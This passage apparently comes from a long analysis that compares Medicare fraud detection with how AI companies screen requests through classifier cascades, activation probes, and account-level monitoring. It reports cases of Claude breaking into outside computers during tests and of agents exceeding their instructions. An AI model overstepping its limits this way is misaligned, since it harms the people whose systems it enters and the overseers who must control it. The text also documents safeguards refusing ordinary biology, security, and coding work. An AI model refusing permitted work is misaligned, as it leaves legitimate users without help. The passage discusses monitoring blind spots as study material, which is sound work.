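CMS had also begun to track the share of investigations originating with FPS that led to action against a provider. That share was 44% in fiscal year 2015 and 38% in 2016, when the target was 45%. These percentages do not measure the precision of FPS, because contractors had already discarded weak leads at triage and an action against a provider does not prove fraud.

The effect on speed was harder to establish. Contractors told GAO that FPS helped them find and triage suspects faster. It analyses claims before payment, whereas the claims in their own analyses could be for services one or two months old. FPS leads also came with the relevant billing data, while a tip could be too vague to check easily. But once an investigation began, it took about as long as any other, because investigators still had to visit the premises and read the records. The earlier leads did let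 them interview patients while their memories were fresh.

These were the contractors' impressions, which GAO could not check because CMS had not recorded how long each stage took. CMS was installing a case-management system that would record the times, but officials expected to need several years of data before they could judge the effect of FPS.

According to GAO's 2026 review, FPS and some of the contractors have analysed claims earlier in processing since 2023. CMS made the change because of "bust-out" schemes, in which fraudsters submit a huge number of false claims at once and try to collect the money before anybody reacts. In 2025 CMS opened a Fraud Defense Operations Center, where its own specialists and law enforcement officials examine suspicious billing together so they can decide on action sooner.

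CMS now tracks the leads from each FPS model and the actions that follow, and uses the results to update or retire models. Contractors can request changes through the system and discuss the models with CMS every month. If a model misses a type of fraud, it produces no lead to track, but a contractor who learns of that fraud from a patient's complaint can tell CMS about it.

About 40% of contractors' cases in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 involved FPS. This figure isn't comparable with the 22% from 2016, which covers only investigations that started from an FPS lead. The newer figure includes any case that used FPS at some point, and CMS will link a case to the system even if information from FPS made no material difference. CMS no longer tracks the main source of each case, because many leads come from several sources at once.

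### The catheter case

If the allegations are true, the 15 suppliers in the urinary catheter case carried out an enormous bust-out. According to CMS's *Urinary Catheter Case Study*, the agency noticed a worrying rise in their billing in early 2023. All 15 had recently changed owners. Buying an existing company can get around Medicare's entrance checks, which for a new equipment supplier include a site visit and fingerprinting of the owners. New owners are supposed to report the purchase, but one contractor told GAO that fraudsters often do not.

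Investigators established that doctors had not ordered the catheters. By July 2024 CMS had held back more than $4.2 billion from the suppliers. It revoked all 15 suppliers' Medicare enrollments between late 2023 and 2024 and barred them from enrolling again for up to ten years. It also replaced hundreds of thousands of patients' Medicare numbers, because the suppliers had used them on suspicious claims.

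In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 19 people over a larger scheme that GAO connects to the catheter suppliers. The announcement, reproduced in CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), alleges that a foreign criminal organisation bought dozens of medical supply companies through front men and used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to submit $10.6 billion in claims. Medicare was due to pay about $4.45 billion of this but paid about $41 million.

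Supplemental insurers, which pay many Medicare patients' share of the bill (usually 20% for equipment), did worse. CMS keeps processing a suspended provider's claims, so the claims appeared as approved in the computers it shares with these insurers. CMS had not told the insurers about the suspensions, partly because of concerns about due process and the suppliers' privacy, and some insurers paid the claims. Private insurers told GAO they might have lost tens of millions of dollars, while the Justice Department put payments in the larger scheme at about $900 million. CMS began sending supplemental insurers lists of suspended providers in December 2025.

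It is not clear how much credit FPS deserves. CMS says that calls to Medicare's telephone line were among the early warnings. The Justice Department credits its own data analysts, among others. In Saha's *Statement on CMS Final Rule to Hold MSSP ACOs Harmless*, the health care company Premier says that it and others drew attention to a 20-fold rise in catheter claims over two years. CMS classed most of the money it saved by revoking the suppliers as unconnected with FPS. The case is good evidence for watching for sudden changes in billing, but weaker evidence for FPS.

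### Why slow overbilling is harder to find

CMS's *Mitigating the Impact of Significant, Anomalous, and Highly Suspect Billing Activity* (2024) defines such billing as a large, unexpected departure from past trends with no clear explanation in policy, supply or demand. The spike in catheter claims stood out from all earlier billing, and nothing had happened to patients in 2023 that would make them need so many more catheters. The rule kept these claims from distorting bonuses for groups of doctors.

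A supplier that adds a few false claims every month is much harder to distinguish from an honest one. Suppose an honest supplier's monthly claims follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A detector that flags any month above 160 claims will wrongly flag about one honest month in 740. It will certainly catch a supplier that suddenly submits 5,000 claims. But if a supplier adds ten false claims a month, its average will be 110, and the detector will flag only about one month in 160. To catch half of these months, CMS would have to lower the threshold to 110, which would also flag 31% of honest months.

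Comparing a supplier's billing with its own past or with its peers may not reveal fraud. A supplier that has padded its bills from the beginning has no honest billing history for comparison, and if its competitors do the same, its bills will look normal next to theirs.

Slow overbilling is also harder to prove. In the catheter case, an investigator could call patients and ask whether they had received any catheters. When the patient and the treatment are real, investigators often have to determine whether the patient needed the treatment or whether the provider charged the right rate, which requires a clinician to read the records. CMS reviews less than 1% of claims this way.

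Catheter billing shows this problem too. In HHS-OIG's *Medicare Improperly Paid Suppliers for Intermittent Urinary Catheters*, auditors sampled claims and found 15 items that did not meet Medicare's requirements. The overpayments totaled $11,399, or about $760 an item, and some may have been honest mistakes. No spike model would have flagged a supplier for an error that small. The auditors estimated that more medical reviews could have saved Medicare about $35 million.

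## How AI companies screen requests and accounts

Medicare sends a suspicious health care provider to a human investigator. An AI company usually sends a suspicious request to another detector, because the user is waiting and there are too many requests for people to read. In this arrangement, which engineers call a cascade, a detector that uses little computation examines every request and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate detector that uses more.

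### Two detectors in a row

Suppose again that a service receives a million requests, 100 of them misuse, and that both detectors have a recall of 95%. The detector that uses less compute has a false alarm rate of 5%, while the one that uses more has a rate of 1%.

1. The cheap detector examines all the requests. It flags 95 of the 100 cases of misuse and 49,995 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, and lets everything else through.
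2. The expensive detector examines those 50,090 requests. If its errors are independent of the cheap detector's, it flags about 90 of the 95 cases of misuse and about 500 of the legitimate requests.
3. The system acts on the 590 requests that both detectors flagged.

The cascade's recall is 95% of 95%, or about 90%, and its false alarm rate is 1% of 5%, or 0.05%. About 15% of its flags are correct. If the company ran the expensive detector alone on every request, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. If the expensive detector costs 100 times as much per request as the cheap one, the cascade costs about 6% as much as running the expensive detector on everything.

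The five cases that the first detector missed never reach the second, which uses more computing. Engineers therefore set the first detector's threshold low, since a false alarm at this stage wastes only a little computing and does not affect the user.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic used a cascade to search its own records for cases where Claude had broken into outside computers during tests and training. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked only for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious.

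An earlier search had covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed the fourth incident because the transcript containing it was not in that group.

Detectors also can't catch misuse in traffic that the company forgets to run them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such gap. Staff later read 62 conversations and 30 transcripts of safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

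### When both detectors make the same mistakes

The 0.05% in the example depends on independent errors. In practice, many of the legitimate requests that reach the expensive detector will be virology homework or security audits, and it may wrongly flag far more than 1% of these. The table keeps the cascade's recall at 90%:

| Legitimate requests passed on that the expensive detector flags | Cascade's false alarm rate | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
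|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |

In the bottom row, the first detector, which uses less computing, flags every legitimate request that the second one wrongly flags. The cascade still saves computing, but it produces as many false alarms as the second detector would alone.

If both detectors miss the same five cases of misuse, however, the cascade catches 95 instead of 90. Overlapping errors can therefore raise recall slightly while multiplying false alarms by 20.

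Medicare investigators can gather new evidence, but a second AI detector usually has only the conversation that the first one analyzed, so its designers can at best make it analyze that conversation differently.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) into a score. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens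 so that one odd word does not trigger it.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that the researchers trained to recognise this kind of harm. The classifier reads the question and answer together, since some answers look harmless on their own. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

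In December 2025 the researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores requests without changing what users receive. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole cascade flagged 0.05% of queries, so about one in 110 of the cases the probe passed on was flagged.

The first version of the system, which Anthropic described in 2025, had refused 0.38% of production queries. The new rate is less than a seventh of that, but the cascade does not explain the drop, as a comparison of four designs shows:

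| Design | Relative computing cost | Production queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer (the older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it flagged only 0.073% of queries, so most of the fall from 0.38% happened before they added a second stage. The final system flags slightly more queries than the two designs above it in the table, but it costs far less and held up best against testers hired to defeat it.

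All these figures are flag rates, and the researchers do not report how many flagged queries were legitimate. The rates also partly reflect the researchers' choice of threshold, because for the first three designs they set the main classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

A flag rate limits the false alarm rate because false alarms cannot outnumber flags. The final system therefore wrongly flags at most about 0.05% of legitimate queries, but its precision could still be very low. If one query in 10,000 sought help with such weapons, at most 20% of the flags would be correct, and if one in 100,000 did, at most 2%.

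The researchers also tested whether the two stages make the same mistakes. On attempts to obtain weapons information, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more of these attempts than combining two classifiers. This is good evidence that the stages miss different attempts, but little evidence about whether they share false alarms, because the test used attempts at misuse rather than legitimate requests.

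The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and its score counts for more than half of the final score. If the probe gives a chemist's harmless question a high score, the question will be wrongly flagged unless the classifier's score is low enough to offset it.

OpenAI has also used two stages to screen biology requests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first is a fast classifier that determines only whether the text is about biology. Such a filter should miss few harmful biology requests, but it sends nearly everything a biologist asks to the second stage, which then has to clear almost all of the legitimate questions.

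Results from small tests can look better than flag rates from real traffic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of them in tests, with no false positives. Anthropic developed it with the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, using synthetic prompts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 300.

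### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind measured false alarm rates for a detector that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it read a prompt. They compared the probes with full language models that classified the same prompts at more than 10,000 times the cost.

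The researchers tested two kinds of harmless short prompt. The first kind was ordinary coding requests, mostly unrelated to security. The second was legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers exploited a software flaw at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Security experts chose and labelled the security questions.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, security questions | Short attack requests missed |
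|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Probe that the researchers selected | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% |

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses AI to write and improve programs, designed a probe that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary prompts but one in 19 security questions. If security questions made up 2% of a service's legitimate prompts, they would account for slightly more than half of the probe's false alarms. The overall false alarm rate would still be only about 0.2%.

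The rates partly reflect the researchers' choice of thresholds, which treated false alarms on ordinary prompts as much more serious than those on security questions. The rates also come from tests, not the live service, although the work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, which works badly when a prompt contains hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe instead scores each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, but this makes longer prompts more likely to trigger a false alarm. On harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the selected probe wrongly flagged 1.2%, while another design that relied on the highest scores wrongly flagged 82%.

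Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, in which the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. The language model doesn't review prompts with high scores, so a harmless security question that the probe scores very high becomes a false alarm. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, runs the classifier on its highest scores too.

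### Looking across conversations

Some companies look for misuse spread over many requests by scoring whole conversations and then combining the results for each account. Medicare's Fraud Prevention System similarly combines its alerts into one record per provider.

Anthropic screens conversations using self-assessments that Claude writes after each response. These take little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation. According to Zhang and colleagues, each assessment gives the type of harm, a priority score for human review, a one-sentence explanation and whether Claude refused. At a 1% false positive rate, the method catches 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier labels high-priority, compared with 78% overall.

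According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the system also groups these flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to the safety team. In one case, the flags led to a single customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

Requiring several flags before acting on an account can prevent many false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and a user has 20 of them. The chance of at least one false flag is 18%, but the chance of three or more is only about 0.1% if the errors are independent. A virologist's harmless conversations may be flagged much more often. If the rate for her is 20%, she has a 79% chance of reaching three flags in 20 conversations under the same assumption.

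Counting flags also puts large customers at a disadvantage. At the same 1% rate, a firm with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 1,000 false alarms. An AI company that ranks accounts by number of flags has to adjust for account size or weigh how serious the flags are.

Timing matters as well, because a flag can come before anyone has done anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, with labels for when the agent first did something harmful and when it completed the harmful task. Some of the tasks consist of a series of requests that each look innocuous. With the false alarm rate capped at 10%, most detectors flagged 78% to 96% of these tasks at some point, but they raised their first flag between the two labelled points in only 14% to 50% of cases.

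Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. Honest users may well take the same steps, so a system that stops everyone at that point will also stop people who would never have gone on to do harm.

The benchmark also includes transcripts in which the agent refuses the harmful request. On most of the models tested, detectors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the cases in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, and warn that a company could interrupt users or send their conversations to reviewers over requests the model was about to decline.

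Whether it is a mistake to flag a request that the model refused depends on the flag's purpose. The flag is useless for blocking an answer, because the model has already withheld it. But the user in these transcripts did ask for something harmful, and a reviewer looking at the account might want to know that. A system that records refusals separately, as Claude's self-assessments do, can ignore these flags when blocking answers and use them when reviewing accounts.

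### Keeping a history of each user

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that combines evidence from a user's separate sessions. Experts first list the components that a harmful project requires. For phishing (stealing passwords with fake messages), these might include a form that collects passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. A language model then checks the AI's output in each session for these components. The detector adds any matches to a permanent list for each user ID and flags the user once the list covers a chosen share of a project's components. Sessions that repeat earlier components or are unrelated to the project do not add to the list.

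Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately had a precision of 96.2% but caught only 44.6% of the attacks. Magnet caught 75.0%, with a precision of about 95%.

Both precision figures come from a balanced test set. If that means half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless users and the session-by-session detector about 1.8%. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, about 2% of either detector's flags would be correct. Magnet would find more of the attacks but raise about twice as many false alarms.

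Because Magnet's list of recorded components only grows, people who use a service for years are also at risk of false alarms. A web developer may build a login page in March, an email template in June and a hosting script in October, all for different clients, and Magnet would record three components of a phishing project. Deleting old records would help the developer, but Magnet would then miss projects that develop slowly. The test covered only phishing and a simple incendiary weapon, and Magnet cannot detect a project unless someone has written a list of its components.

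All such methods require the company to keep data that it could otherwise delete. An example is Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms. Isak and Dressman link sessions through a user ID, and suggest that future detectors could also use payment details, devices or network addresses.

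Anthropic responded to their objections with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. A business stores its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the business's login details. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own.

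When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case for the customer's security staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. The alerts can also reveal an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

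The customer's staff may judge a flag better than Anthropic's staff would, because they can find out whether a colleague had permission to test a server, which the conversation may not show. But they are reviewing their own organisation, so the arrangement works better for catching misuse by a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password than for catching a business whose managers are behind the misuse.

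### Blocking first and reviewing later

Medicare contractors gather evidence before CMS suspends a provider suspected of fraud. AI companies handle a single request in roughly the reverse order. When a classifier flags a request to Claude, the system can withhold the answer immediately, and any human review comes later.

According to an older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, while staff audit the automated systems and decide difficult cases. Staff therefore spend part of their time checking the detector as a whole instead of each decision it makes.

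Reviewing every flag would take many people. A service that received 100 million requests a day and flagged 0.05% of them would produce 50,000 flags daily. Spending five minutes on each would require more than 500 full-time reviewers, and users would still have to wait for their answers. By comparison, Medicare's contractors opened fewer than 3,000 investigations in fiscal year 2016.

The order is closer to Medicare's when the company decides what to do about an account. Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block answers as they happen, according to 凤凰网, so its safety team can look at an account's flags together.

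Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates whole operations, is the nearest counterpart to Medicare's investigators. Anthropic says the team used what it learned to strengthen the company's safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Unlike Medicare's investigators, the team has no patients to call and no power to inspect premises.

### When a fallback softens a false alarm

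An automatic block does less damage if the user still gets a useful answer from a less capable model. Besides Fable 5, Anthropic uses this fallback on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For example, flagged requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) go to the older Opus 4.8, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.

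Handing flagged requests to an older model makes sense when the danger lies in what only the newer model can do. A criminal then gets only help that was already available, and a legitimate user may still get everything they need. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the kind of long research that could create serious risks. The more capable Opus 5.5 has a fallback that sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5.

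Falling back to an older model helps much less when the user chose the newer one because the older one could not do the job. The older model also has its own safeguards, which may block the request too. Requests that seem designed to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model, have no fallback.

One false alarm can also affect the rest of a conversation, which stays on the older model after a fallback until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, the classifiers may flag it again. They also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the flag may come from a passage the user did not write and has not seen. Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again.

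Software developers have to set up the fallback themselves. If they haven't, a flagged request returns only a notice that the model stopped, and their customers get no answer from Claude. If the biology classifier blocks a request before Claude produces any output, the developer still pays for it. Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it does so only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

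Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic runs one verification programme for defensive security work and another for life sciences, although Opus 5.5 is not yet available through the security programme. The company is also making its classifiers' decisions depend partly on how much it trusts the account. This could reduce false alarms for the people who now receive the most, because a virology question from a verified laboratory is less likely to be misuse than the same question from an anonymous new account.

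## What a false alarm costs the person flagged

A virologist whose harmless question triggers a classifier may lose a few seconds or her whole account, depending on what the company does next. If the flag sits in a log that nobody acts on, she loses almost nothing. Most of the cost comes from the action:

| Cost | In Medicare | On an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Prepayment review holds up payment while clinicians read the records | The user rewords the message and tries again |
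| Lost answer | No close equivalent | The system refuses, and no other model answers |
| Worse answer | No close equivalent | A less capable model answers |
| Lost income | Suspension withholds a provider's payments | A developer's product stops working for its customers |
| Lost access | Revocation ends the right to bill | The company closes the account |
| Report to the authorities | A contractor refers the provider to OIG | The company reports the user to the police or another authority |

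A count of false alarms can mislead if it ignores the action taken after each one. Ten thousand false alarms that each take up one minute of a user's time waste about 167 hours in total, while ten that each shut down a business with 20 employees put 200 people out of work.

The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A company can reopen an account, but it can't recall a report once the police have begun to investigate. Medicare can release suspended payments, but the money may arrive after the business has closed.

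### What a payment freeze does to a business

Suppose a mental health clinic takes in $400,000 a month, $280,000 of it from a public insurance programme. It spends $380,000 a month, mostly on wages, and has $600,000 in the bank. All its claims are proper.

If prepayment review delays each of the programme's payments by two months, the clinic receives only $120,000 in each of the first two months and spends $520,000 of its savings. The programme's payments resume in the third month, and the clinic survives with $80,000 left. If the programme suspends payment instead, its money doesn't arrive in the third month either, and the clinic can't pay that month's wages, even if it is refunded in full a year later.

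In a similar case under Medicaid, New Mexico's Human Services Department suspended payments in 2013 to 15 non-profit organisations that treated mental illness and addiction, after a consulting firm's audit put their overbilling at $36 million. The New Mexico Human Services Department (2013) called the suspension temporary, but the state also hired companies from Arizona to take over most of the services. These had been available to about 30,000 adults and children, according to the Washington Examiner's *No fraud charges against provider by New Mexico*.

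The state's attorney general cleared the last two organisations in April 2016, almost three years later. His investigators found about $1.16 million in overbilling, roughly 3% of the alleged amount, and no evidence of fraud at any of the 15 (New Mexico Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Balderas Clears Final Two Behavioral Health Providers*, 2016). By then most of the organisations had gone out of business (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2016). Two of the five Arizona replacements had also left, and a third was planning to.

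Ten of the organisations sued. The New Mexico Human Services Department (2019) settled the last five lawsuits for $10 million, more than six years after the freeze. According to the agreement, quoted by the Associated Press (2019), the department froze the payments without any credible allegations of fraud, some organisations had to close and patients could not get treatment. The wording of the settlement is weaker evidence that the allegations were wrong than the attorney general's investigation, because both sides wanted to end the lawsuits and a new governor, who had campaigned on rebuilding these services, was in office by then.

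The largest share, about $2.9 million, went to Santa Maria El Mirador, which had shrunk from 650 employees to about 200. Its chief executive said the organisation had spent that much over six years on defending itself and staying in business. It had closed services for children with severe emotional problems, and she did not know whether it would reopen them.

The consultants examined a sample of claims and extrapolated from it. These accounts of the freeze don't mention a predictive model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New Mexico clears 10 behavioral health providers of fraud accusations*, the New Mexico audit used a formula to extrapolate from 150 randomly chosen claims. This method can turn a few errors into a very large sum. For example, if an auditor found that 15 of 150 claims, each worth $100, were wrong, the observed error would be $1,500, but the same error rate applied to 100,000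 claims would give $1 million.

Many Medicare investigations also start with a complaint or a tip, so a wrongful suspension may not result from a model's error. The New Mexico case is evidence of how much damage a suspension can do, whatever prompted it, but not of how often models lead to wrongful suspensions.

### What audits cost hospitals

Medicare's recovery audits harm each organisation less, but they affect far more organisations. Private firms called recovery audit contractors look for payments that Medicare should not have made, including payments for unnecessary hospital stays. The firms keep 9% to 12.5% of what they recover. They are separate from the program integrity contractors that investigate fraud.

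In nearly all audits of hospital stays, a firm's algorithm flags individual claims, and a nurse or medical coder then asks the hospital for the patient's records and reviews them. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) reports that 57% of these reviews in 2011 found no error, so in most cases the hospital had to produce records for a correct claim. Another 37% found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6% that it had paid too little.

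Four firms each audited hospitals in their own region, with borders along state lines, and some audited much more aggressively than others. To find out what the audits cost and saved, Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of a border, before and after 2011, when Medicare first let the firms look for unnecessary stays. Simply comparing hospitals that had many audits with hospitals that had few would have been misleading, because the firms go after the claims they think most likely to be wrong.

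When a firm audited one percentage point more of a hospital's admissions, the hospital admitted about 2% fewer patients. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on auditing. Most of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients, rather than from money the firms recovered.

Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. They spent about five times as much as Medicare spent on checking them. For each extra percentage point of audits in 2011, Medicare had spent about $88,000 per hospital by 2015, and the hospital had spent about $455,000.

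Most of the hospitals' spending came in a single burst in 2011, which Shi attributes largely to investments such as software that checks whether an admission meets an insurer's rules. Answering auditors' letters was probably not the main expense, since that cost should have continued for as long as the audits did. The software may prevent real mistakes, so not all of this money was wasted. But even a hospital that had been admitting the right patients had a reason to buy it, because its claims could still be audited.

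Patients could also have been harmed if hospitals had turned away people who needed a bed. Shi tested this using a 2013 rule that stopped the audit firms from questioning the need for any stay that spanned two midnights. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight had to stay longer to span two midnights than those who arrived just before, so their stays were more likely to be open to audit. In Florida, hospitals began to admit fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. Among patients of middling severity, admissions fell by as much as 25%, yet these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Return visits don't capture patients who die at home, but a rougher check of Medicare data found no rise in deaths either.

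The audits closed few if any hospitals. At the programme's peak, the audit firms took back about 3% of the average hospital's Medicare income from inpatient stays, and border hospitals with more audits were no more likely to close. In both the hospital and New Mexico cases, an audit suggested overbilling, but the hospital auditors demanded individual payments back, while New Mexico stopped all Medicaid payments to the organisations before it had established what any of them owed.

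### Complaints about blocked answers

Users of AI services most often report false alarms that left them without an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, programmers complained that its filters were blocking ordinary work. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, says that more than 30 such complaints appeared that month on the public page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users said the filters had blocked routine software development, protein structure calculations, teaching material for security courses and even prompts in Russian.

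In a thread titled *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a programmer described asking the model to find files saved in the wrong text format. The model found more than 160 and had begun fixing them when the programmer received a notice alleging a violation of Anthropic's policy. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on behalf of Cursor, the code editor both posters were using, attributed the problem to Anthropic's filters and said Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code.

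Complaints like these show what kinds of work the filters interrupt, but they can't show how often it happens. Thirty reports might cover everyone affected, or thousands more people might have had the same problem and not reported it. Outsiders also have only the user's word that a request was harmless. The reply about Cursor is stronger evidence than a single complaint because it describes traffic from many users, but it gives no numbers.

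Researchers had a different complaint about Claude Fable 5 in June. They objected that it passed questions about biology, chemistry and security to an older model, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. Those users saw a notice, but for requests about developing advanced language models, Anthropic had limited the model's help without telling the user. People who know they got a worse answer can go elsewhere, but those who don't know may blame the idea they were testing or build on a poor result.

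Anthropic soon made these safeguards visible and apologised. In an explanation that Willison reproduces on his weblog, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Telling users about blocks may therefore mean that some are blocked more often, at least for a while. It still seems better for them, because they can only report or work around a false alarm that they know about.

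### What the logs show

Several organisations that test AI models recorded how Fable 5's safeguards handled each request. Vals AI ran the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for the run. The model ranked second, with 93.18%, when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 94th, with 55.56%, when every refusal counted as a wrong answer.

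The gap of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the safeguards must have blocked at least that share of an ordinary science exam. A student with the fallback switched on would have lost very little, but a developer who had not set it up would have lost more than a third of the answers.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used the fallback because the model refused so many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity. The higher score measures how the two models perform together, and neither score shows what Fable 5 could do by itself. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

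Other testers had similar trouble. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because test questions include more hard science than ordinary use does. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day data retention would have exposed secret questions.

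The problem continued with Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that 195 of 262 tasks on the SRE Bench benchmark needed help from an older model. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on biology tasks 10,552 times. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one of the company's benchmarks and refused all of its long tasks. It almost always refused work on pathogens, which the safeguards are meant to restrict, but it also refused some less obviously dangerous work, such as assessing how a person's genes affect their response to a drug. It never refused a task about zebrafish or mice.

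Outside the biosecurity tests, most of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. A biologist refused at that point loses the work in progress as well as the answer, unless a fallback model takes over.

The software used to run the model also affected how often it refused. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio ran it through a program called Pi, and 16.8% of the time through Claude Code. Two biologists with the same question could therefore face very different safeguards without knowing why.

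Even developers who use the fallback can fail to apply it to some requests. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that every request must carry the fallback setting. Features such as a retry button often build their own requests and omit the setting, so a customer who presses "retry" after a block may get no answer.

These logs are much stronger evidence than the complaints, because they include the requests that went through as well as those that didn't. But testers choose their tasks, so the percentages do not apply to everyday users. The percentages also include some refusals of tasks that were dangerous.

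### Why some professions carry most of the cost

Fable 5's score fell by 0.22 points on a general index and by 37.6 points on a science exam, both measured on the same day. A lawyer could use the model for months without noticing the safeguards, while a biologist might encounter them in the first hour.

The people who study or prevent a harm use much the same words as those who cause it. A security analyst takes malware apart, a microbiologist asks how a bacterium resists antibiotics, and an emergency doctor asks what dose of a drug is lethal. Anthropic's first biology classifier for Fable 5 interfered with clinical questions as well as laboratory work, until the company narrowed it in August 2026.

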